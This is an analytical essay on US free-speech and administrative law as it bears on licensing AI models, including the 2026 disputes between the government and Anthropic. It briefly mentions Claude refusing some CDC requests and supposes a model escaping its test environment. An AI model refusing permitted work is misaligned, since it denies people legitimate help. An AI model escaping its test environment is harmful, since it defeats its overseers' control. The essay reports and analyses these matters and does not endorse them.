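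Computer code is a harder case because it both explains ideas to programmers and makes machines act. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. Export rules required a licence, which the State Department refused for both. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Bernstein because cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government let Bernstein publish before the rehearing. In Junger v. Daley (2000) another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges should consider what the code can do. The Second Circuit agreed in 2001 that code can be speech, but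 upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

Programmers shortened these decisions to the slogan "code is speech", which is broader than what the judges held. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected the slogan in a case about files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey forbids people to distribute such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The court compared purely functional code to a car engine, which nobody builds to express an idea. It adopted a five-factor test for separating code that communicates ideas to human readers from code that does not, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains.

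The company behind the files, Defense Distributed, lost because its complaint contained too few facts to show that its code was expressive. The ruling may still help technology companies, because it improved their chances of protecting code that judges consider expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). Defense Distributed (2026) then asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates or only code with some further sign of expressiveness. In September the Court told New Jersey to respond to the petition (Edwards, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, 2026). The Court may still decline the case, but if it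 takes it, its answer will matter for AI.

Model weights look even less like speech than gun files do. Rozenshtein (2024), a Minnesota law professor, points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot read. People share them to run the model, seldom to explain anything. The paper responds to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), which had led civil-society groups in warning the government that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment.

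Scientists can learn from weights by taking a model apart, so a defender of open release may argue that weights are a form of communication. Rozenshtein replies with an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. The best way to teach someone how a padlock works is to hand over the padlock, but that does not make the padlock speech. Otherwise, robbing a bank would also be speech, since it shows people how to rob banks. The reply is convincing against a general right to publish weights, but less convincing when a researcher trains a small model with a hidden flaw and publishes the weights so that colleagues can test a claim about such flaws. Rozenshtein accepts that distributing weights can sometimes carry a protected message. Even then, the government could restrict distribution if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and went no further than necessary.

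The speech argument is strongest for a model's outputs, because they consist of words. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) offers two grounds for protecting them. The first is the public's right to receive information. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans send in a postcard before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them. In Thomas v. Collins (1945), it struck down a Texas law that required union organisers to obtain a licence before recruiting, partly because workers had a right to hear them. Barthold reasons that if Americans may receive propaganda from a hostile state, they may receive answers from a chatbot.

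Barthold also argues that AI developers exercise editorial control when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. He compares this to social media companies choosing which posts to show, which the Supreme Court indicated was editorial judgement in Moody v. NetChoice (2024). Paradis draws a similar conclusion from the case in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). But in 2025, a federal judge in Florida wrote that the chatbot company Character.AI had failed to explain why words "strung together" by a language model are speech. The mother of a teenager who had killed himself had sued the company, and the parties later settled.

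Other scholars doubt that outputs are speech at all. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model intends nothing, so it does not speak and its users have no speech to receive. The law professor Peter Salib agrees that outputs are not protected speech, but thinks they deserve some lesser protection, like that of loudspeakers, because people use them to speak and listen. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, takes what seems the most workable view, that a restriction on AI can raise a serious First Amendment problem if it affects human speakers or listeners, even if AI has no rights of its own. Courts have struck down some laws on that basis. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) cites a ruling against California's law on election deepfakes, which restricted political satire along with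 deception.

Barthold's cases are strong against laws that dictate what a chatbot may discuss, and most of the proposals he attacks are of that kind, such as bans on AI companions for minors. They are weaker against a licence based on danger. When Congress limited lead in children's products in 2008, the limit covered old picture books because of their ink, not their stories. Testing whether a model can break into computers is closer to testing for lead than to reviewing the stories. In 2000 the Second Circuit let the government require registration from a company whose software told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, because customers were supposed to follow the signals mechanically. That reasoning fits an AI agent whose text makes other computers act, but not a chatbot that explains virology to a student.

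### A refused licence

Suppose that Congress creates an agency to approve models above a compute threshold, and a company applies to publish the weights of a new one. The agency's testers strip out the safeguards, as anyone who downloaded the model could. They find that people with no training in biology get much further towards making a dangerous virus with the model than with a search engine, and the agency refuses the licence. If a judge accepts Rozenshtein's view of weights, the company has no speech claim of its own and must rely on ordinary administrative law. The judge might instead decide that the refusal affects the rights of people who would have used the model, and apply Freedman.

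The agency first needs a clear standard. A law that let it refuse any model posing "an unacceptable risk" would probably fail, since an official could use those words against a model whose politics he disliked. A law that specified the dangerous ability and how to measure it would stand a better chance. The New Jersey gun case is encouraging for the government here, because the Third Circuit rejected a complaint that the phrase "may be used" was too vague, reasoning that a file either can program a printer to make a gun or cannot. But dangerous help with biology is a matter of degree, so the statute would have to specify how much is too much. The White House would have trouble meeting the requirement for a clear standard if it applied to the framework it could use to review advanced models. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) describes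 suing to obtain that framework because the government has not published it.

The agency must also act fast. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld a customs law on obscene imports by reading deadlines into it: 14 days for the government to go to court and 60 days for the court to decide. Deadlines matter even more for AI, because models lose value quickly. If a model loses half its commercial value every six months, a 60-day delay costs about a fifth of that value, and a two-year lawsuit costs about 94 per cent, even if the company wins. Companies must also sue promptly. In 2026 a judge declined to suspend a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people in photographs because Elon Musk's company xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to Techdirt's *Judge: Losing Your First Amendment Rights Is No Longer "Irreparable"* (2026).

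Finally, the agency must be the one to go to court and prove its case. It would have to show a judge the test results and give the company a fair chance to dispute them, even if some of the biology were secret. Among current proposals, the version of Anthropic's framework that would require the agency to sue comes closest to this. The Supreme Court has sometimes excused licensors from going to court when they apply neutral criteria to a business and do not judge what it says, so a well-drafted AI licence might not need the full procedure. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024), the appeals court in Washington rejected a similar challenge to copyright law. Researchers who want to break the digital locks on copyrighted works may need an exemption from the Librarian of Congress, and the plaintiffs had argued that this system was a licence to speak.

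Refusing a licence can be unlawful even if the agency follows the correct procedure. The judge must still decide whether the agency objected to the model's words or to its behaviour. If it objected to the words, the refusal must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think a ban on biological weapons instructions could pass. They rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful negotiation to listed terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack.

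The comparison is imperfect, because the Court stressed that the law left people free to speak independently and banned only help given in coordination with terrorists or under their direction. A company that publishes model weights isn't coordinating with anyone. A better defence of the refusal is that it is narrow, since the company could still offer the same model through its own servers, with filters, to nearly everyone with a lawful use for it.

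If the testers had instead refused the model because it escaped from its test environment, they would be judging its conduct, and the judge would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which asks only for an important interest and a reasonable fit. Governments have met that standard with aims as modest as highway safety. A refusal based on loss of control, the risk safety advocates fear most, would therefore face the easier test. It would also rest on weaker evidence, and Mark and Scher warn that some judges may find the risk too speculative. Free-speech advocates can also fairly reply that safety training can change a model's politics or make it refuse harmless questions, so a licence that rewards such training can suppress lawful speech even if no official intends it to.

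### A classified paper

Suppose a university researcher with no government money or security clearance discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the compute. The government fears that the method would make its compute threshold ineffective, so it declares the paper secret and asks a court to stop a journal from printing it. Barnett proposes this kind of restriction, and it would have to meet Stewart's test.

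The damage must be direct, but five things would have to happen between this paper's publication and a disaster. Someone would have to reproduce the method, obtain the chips, train a dangerous model, misuse it or lose control of it, and then do catastrophic harm before anyone could intervene. Even if each step had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent, far below what "surely" requires. The damage would not be immediate either, since training alone takes months. The government could show that the damage was irreparable, because nobody can withdraw an idea that other people have read, but it would still lose because it must meet the other requirements too.

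Safety advocates might answer that a one-in-three chance of catastrophe is reason enough to stop a paper, and as a matter of policy they would be right. American courts once reasoned similarly. In Dennis v. United States (1951), the Supreme Court upheld prison sentences for leaders of the Communist Party, using a formula that weighed the gravity of an evil against its improbability. Under that formula, a grave enough evil can justify almost any restriction, however unlikely the evil is. The Court abandoned this approach in 1969 and now protects even advocacy of violence unless the speaker is inciting imminent lawless action and likely to produce it.

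A court has blocked a scientific article on grounds like these at least once. In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to publish an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act's rule that such information is secret from the moment it is created. A federal judge in Wisconsin stopped publication, reasoning that a nuclear war would end the right to life and with it every other right. About six months later a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ever ruled on the injunction. The judge was ruling on a weapon that had already been built and tested, and a government worried about an AI training method could not point to one. The injunction also bound only one publisher, so it could not keep the information secret once someone else published it.

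Mark and Scher therefore conclude that licensing is easier to defend than classifying research. A licensing law can state its criteria in advance and test what a model does, while an enforced secrecy order is a classic prior restraint. MIRI, whose researcher Scher supervised the work, calls the paper a starting point and says the subject is outside its team's expertise. But MIRI wants strict limits on AI development, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles. The conclusion is awkward for Barnett, because restricting research is the part of his scheme least likely to survive in court. The government can still make secrecy a condition of a contract or grant, as the CIA does with its officers. Companies may also keep their own discoveries secret, since the First Amendment restrains only the government.

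### Limits that do not depend on speech

A president who wanted a licensing scheme would first need a statute, because no federal agency has general authority over the capabilities of AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes voluntary standards and cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for his 2023 order requiring AI companies to report on their models, and nobody challenged the requirement in court before President Trump revoked the order. But the Act exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher doubt that it would support a ban on release.

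Courts would probably also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic or political importance. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court relied on it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using a general provision of the Clean Air Act to push power companies away from coal. Two years later it held that judges should no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law. Congress could still create an AI licence under these rulings, but it would have to vote for it openly, which should please critics worried about technocracy.

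Once an AI agency had authority, it would have to act quickly, but the usual rulemaking procedure is slow. White House review of a draft rule can take up to 90 days, public comment often takes 60, and review of the final rule can take another 90. That is 240 days, not counting any time spent writing. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, and at that rate it would fall by a factor of about 4.5 in that time. An agency can skip public comment in an emergency or when a rule concerns military or foreign affairs. An AI agency would be tempted to use those exceptions often, and the public would then lose its main chance to object before a rule took effect.

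The Constitution also requires due process, meaning notice and a fair hearing before the government takes away something a person is legally entitled to. Mark and Scher want any licensing law to state when a developer acquires such an interest in a model. A company applying for its first licence may have no entitlement yet, but one whose customers already rely on a model has a much stronger claim. The question arose in practice in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, one within days of its launch, as the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka describes.

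Laws that only require companies to publish information may also be vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. California makes AI developers post summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge declined xAI's request to suspend that law but said the company had "a distinct possibility" of winning later, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts are more lenient when a law demands plain facts about a product than when it demands opinions on a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that made online services assess the risks they pose to children. A public report on whether a model might cause a catastrophe is also an opinion on a controversial subject. The legal arguments some libertarians make against licensing could therefore threaten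 the transparency laws they offer as a milder alternative.

### Prior restraint as a political phrase

Critics also use "prior restraint" for licences that would probably survive in court. *Freedom First*, from the libertarian group The Advocates, applies the phrase to any rule that requires developers to get approval before releasing a product to the public. That definition would also cover the FDA's approval of drugs. The phrase is politically useful because it associates licensing with censorship. It also appeals to lawyers, because a company has a far better chance of winning if it can turn a dispute about a product into one about speech. According to *LLMs and SCOTUS*, from the economist Bryan Caplan's newsletter Bet On It, the Supreme Court has let the government regulate the economy almost as it likes for more than 80 years, while protection for speech has probably never been stronger.

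Some people who want that outcome think the slogans are hindering it. After the June order, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called on lawyers to move beyond "code is speech" and look for cases that show how people express themselves by making and using frontier models (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*). This is sound advice, since Defense Distributed lost because it lacked such facts.

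The phrase "prior restraint" has much less legal force in Europe than in the United States. Barthold presents free access to ideas as a distinctively American inheritance. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas, and in 1996 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's refusal to certify a short video about Saint Teresa of Ávila that its film censors considered blasphemous. The court scrutinises prior restraints carefully but does not presume that they are unlawful. A European company that was refused an AI licence could still argue that the refusal was disproportionate, but it would not start with a presumption in its favour. Much of Latin America is stricter than the United States, at least on paper. The American Convention on Human Rights, which the United States signed but never ratified, forbids prior censorship almost entirely,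 and in 2001 the Inter-American Court ordered Chile to lift its ban on the film *The Last Temptation of Christ*.

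## Control without a law in the United States, 2026

No American law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. Yet in late June 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could offer its newest flagship model to the public until the government agreed. Four months earlier, the defence secretary had tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that does business with the armed forces. Critics of safety proposals had long predicted that officials would abuse control over AI, and these events are the best evidence so far on whether they were right. Both sides have trouble using this evidence, because the officials relied on old procurement and export laws and belonged to an administration that had campaigned against regulating AI.

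### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon some uses that were barred to ordinary customers, such as offensive hacking, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered.

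The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance is already illegal. But Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, explained on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that the law often does not count it as surveillance when an agency buys data, such as the user locations that weather apps and many others sell. Until now agencies have lacked the analysts to examine everyone's data, but AI could do that work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that a model could examine one frame from each of America's roughly 100 million security cameras every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year. If the price keeps falling tenfold a year, the cost would be $300 million two years later. His arithmetic is right, although the government would also need access to the cameras.

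On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for saboteurs and spies, or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the changeover. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, excluded Anthropic only from work on national security systems. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, e-mailed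 him that they were "very close here".

Michael had given the government's reasons two days earlier in a four-page memo. He called Claude a black box that a hostile company might disable or alter during a war. He wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and that it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. In court the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, based her argument mainly on distrust of Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the Pentagon had to act too quickly to use a milder measure.

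The Pentagon had some reason to worry. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and no commander wants a model to refuse orders during a battle, or to have to wait for a company to respond. But the evidence before Lin showed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind.

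### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin heard the challenge under a procurement law from 2010. She sided with Anthropic provisionally in March, in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, and on nearly every claim in August. She ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech, that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, and that the law gave Hegseth no power to order a general boycott. She also doubted that the government really considered Anthropic a danger. Days before calling it one, Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national defence, and from April officials were discussing how to use its new Mythos model.

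Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the label. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime. On 25 September it upheld the label, two to one.

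The judges disagreed mainly about a definition. Congress had defined a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this definition covers only hostile acts. The majority relied on the words' ordinary meanings, by which to manipulate something is to control it skilfully and to deny is to decline to allow. Under this reading no bad motive was necessary, so the court considered only what Anthropic does. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it from doing necessary military work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

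Judge Karen Henderson dissented, because she thought Congress had deliberate subversion in mind and that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint on behalf of other technology suppliers in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

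The courts reached different results partly because the 2010 law covers sabotage by an "adversary" and the 2018 law covers sabotage by "any person". But the D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, so two federal courts now disagree about whether the same official violated the Constitution on the same occasion. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbidding contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Anthropic could contest the label, but the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide even on an expedited schedule.

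### A voluntary scheme and a private letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The administration had promised to leave AI alone but now wanted early access to such models. Trump planned to sign an executive order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other partners received it. The version he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30, as the lobbying firm BGR explains in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

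Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, security agencies design a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered". Developers may ask whether a model is covered, let the government examine it, and help the government choose the trusted partners who receive it first. In the same section, Trump declared that nothing in it authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

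Ten days later, on the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5, which the company had just released to the public, or Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not quickly check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic announced the shutdown in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and a US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

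The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law the Commerce Department can tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chips for China, but never one this broad. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so an export rule can apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the court review that agency decisions ordinarily face, so a company has little chance to challenge one as arbitrary.

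Officials acted because someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. That was a serious reason if the danger was real, because a model that finds software flaws helps attackers until defenders fix them. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because the government published no evidence and gave Anthropic only a verbal account.

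The official's remark suggests that the government wanted Fable offline for Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government used export law simply because it was available. This is probably correct, although Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, later described the problem as "diversion risks", the usual language of export control.

### How "voluntary" became de facto licensing

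An official has discretion when no published standards govern how he uses a power. Every government needs a little discretion, but Lutnick had a great deal in June 2026. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American organisations. In his letter he reserved the right to change the licence requirements and the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

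On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested the limited release and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". According to The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*, Lutnick had reportedly telephoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, to warn him against releasing the model without approval, and the government had removed some foreign firms from OpenAI's list. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic, after what he described as two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026, in Fortune). The public could use Fable again on 1 July. On 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

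This is de facto licensing, in which companies must in practice seek the government's approval although no law requires it. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains how a voluntary scheme can have that effect. The test is classified, so a company can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part. The government also helps to choose who gets early access, so a company that stays out may lose valuable customers. Reddy considers whether companies might ignore the scheme, but after 12 June they knew what might happen to one that released a model against the government's wishes. Patel had pointed out in March that a president can punish a company in other ways, such as delaying permits for the power stations its data centres need or putting pressure on its suppliers.

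*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls these actions a stark contradiction of the June order. Strictly speaking, they do not contradict it, because Trump's disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises, and officials remained free to use export law. The disclaimer therefore gave AI companies much less protection than it seemed to.

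In early August the agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework, and the government declined to publish it. Several senators have written to ask for details, and there is now a lawsuit to obtain it. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee the same status. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but voters could not find out if it did.

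The three powers differ in who decides, what they cover, how a company can contest them and when they end.

| Power | Who decides | What it covers | How a company can contest it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain label | Defense secretary | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it | Appeal to the Pentagon within 30 days, or go to court | No end date |
| Letter of 12 June | Commerce secretary | Access by any foreign national to two named models | Private negotiation, with very little court review | When the secretary chooses (he withdrew it after 18 days) |
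| Voluntary framework | NSA director, for which models it covers | Models with strong hacking ability, judged by a secret test | No right to sue under the order | No end date |

On most of these points the powers are authoritarian but hardly technocratic. The Economist notes that the Commerce Department has little technical expertise. According to Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, the government's body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was under an order to stop work for most of the crisis. Politicians made the decisions, with little input from the experts who might have told them whether the jailbreak mattered.

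The direct cost of the delays was modest. If a model loses half its commercial value every six months, 18 days offline costs about 7 per cent of that value. Ball worries more about investment, since companies may hesitate to build data centres if they cannot know how many customers the government will let them serve.

The episode also shows that such power has limits even without the courts. The Economist reports that David Sacks, who had at first defended the administration's treatment of Mythos, warned that departing from a pro-innovation strategy was dangerous. The controls ended within days of his warning. But they might have lasted much longer if the company had had fewer allies or if fewer people had missed the model.

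### The argument from elected authority

Hegseth defended the supply chain label as a matter of democracy, writing that the president and the people would control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, has made the fullest argument for this view:

1. Elected leaders should control the military.
2. Even an innocent-looking contract term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting.
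3. A company that enforces such a term makes some of those judgements itself.
4. The company therefore takes over decisions that belong to elected leaders.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes a similar argument in the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. The institute, which is close to Trump, adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter vital technology is a danger even if it intends no harm.

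Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and has long favoured government oversight of AI, answers in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026) that all this may be a good reason for the government to buy from someone else. He thinks Luckey confuses two meanings of believing in democracy. Voters should choose the leaders who run the army, but nobody has to sell those leaders a product on whatever terms they demand. Patel agrees, and says he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms if he were defence secretary. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet during a war that he thinks Congress has not authorised. No army could depend on such a supplier, but that does not give the government the right to ruin him.

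Wiblin is right about this. As Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit, a government that distrusts Claude can decide not to buy it, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Scott Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions when it signed the contract. Wiblin's appeal to a poll is weaker, because poll respondents have no authority over the army either. In that poll, Americans were nearly twice as likely to say that companies should be able to restrict military use of their AI as to say that the military should use it however it wants.

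Luckey's defenders can reply that leaving was not so easy, because Claude was the only leading model then running on the Pentagon's classified systems. That is an argument for writing a long notice period into the contract, but it does not justify punishing a company that has offered to leave. It might even be an argument for using the Defense Production Act, which Alexander considers less bad than the label because the government would have to compel the company openly and take the political blame.

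The argument from elected authority also fits the events of June poorly. Members of Congress are elected too, and they had not voted to require permission to release AI models. The president had just disclaimed such a system. The belief that elected leaders should control AI is a better reason to ask for a statute than to defend a private letter.

### Whether safety advocates got what they asked for

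The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked safety advocates for wanting "government control of AI" and then opposing it as soon as it arrived. Wiblin answers that people can favor some kinds of control and oppose others. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets in an emergency and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't address the related worry that people should consider what a corrupt chief would do with the power before they create it.

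Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thought Anthropic was naive. He reasoned that if AI is comparable to nuclear weapons, as Amodei says, no state would let a private company set conditions on how the state uses it. Wiblin replies that predictable behaviour can still be wrong. He also argued that the government was not acting from fear of AI's power, since it had singled out one company and offered its rivals looser terms. That was a fair inference when he recorded it in March, but it is weaker now because the government held back OpenAI as well in June. Only one of the two courts has vindicated Anthropic's resistance.

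Patel takes the worry about the fire chief furthest. He thinks safety advocates, and Anthropic in particular, have been naive to ask for regulation at all. He writes that "catastrophic risk", "autonomy risk" and "threats to national security" can mean whatever a government wants, so a law built on them would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could call a model manipulative for criticising the president's tariffs, or an autonomy risk for refusing to help with surveillance. As a precedent, he cites the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation, on the theory that any of them might become relevant later. He also asks what officials would do with a law written for AI if they could use laws about foreign components and wartime factories against an AI company.

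He would ban particular harmful uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against AI surveillance by the state. He admits that some regulation is probably inevitable, that it could help companies slow down together, and that he does not know how to design a regulator that would not tempt a despot.

The D.C. Circuit strengthened Patel's case six months later. Congress had written about sabotage and malicious functions, but the judges read those words to cover a company that openly insisted on its contract. If judges can read "manipulate" that broadly, they could do the same with "catastrophic."

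Many people who want licensing regard the June intervention as the worst form of it. Transformer, a publication about AI, thinks truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June system arbitrary because officials acted after the release, without agreed tests or thresholds. Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Economist notes the irony that, of the three leading companies, only Anthropic favours a government veto. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but would require public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to override him. Legislators have since introduced bills that address some of these concerns, including an AI Kill Switch Act.

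No such law existed in 2026, so the year's events cannot show whether one would have restrained the government. They also cannot show how officials in general behave, since this administration had a particular quarrel with one of the two companies. Even the Center for American Progress, which deeply distrusts the administration, allows that another president might legitimately have restricted Mythos. Nobody outside the government can say whether the June order prevented an attack.

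The events of 2026 show that officials may restrict AI even if Congress passes no law about it. Once they were frightened, they found powers in statutes that Congress had written for other purposes. Patel's advice to avoid a new regulator would leave those powers in place. So would a new licensing law, unless Congress made its procedure the only way to restrict a model. Otherwise, a president could use whichever law had the fewest safeguards. The Center for American Progress recognizes this problem and wants its safeguards to apply whatever authority a president invokes.

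It will also be harder to keep a regulator independent of the president. At the end of June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss the heads of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission at will, except at the Federal Reserve. A commission that licensed AI models would presumably fall under the same rule, even if Congress gave its members fixed terms and divided the seats between the parties. Ball would therefore leave technical judgements to private auditors under government supervision, with politicians deciding only how safe models must be. Mowshowitz expects that the country will still have regulators, but that they will depend on the president.

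## Emergency powers, pauses and bans

After the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, members of Congress introduced two bills that would explicitly give the government power to stop AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would let an official order a company to shut down a model after something went wrong. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw some kinds of AI and halt work on others until a new department wrote rules. Critics call such powers authoritarian, but an objection to one bill often does not apply to the other.

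An emergency power lets officials act faster, or with fewer checks, than the law normally allows. How dangerous it is depends on its trigger (what officials must find before they use it), its scope (who they can give orders to, and about what), its duration, and its review (who can overturn an order, and how soon). A vague trigger does less harm if a court can rule within days, and an order with no end date does less harm if it covers only one product.

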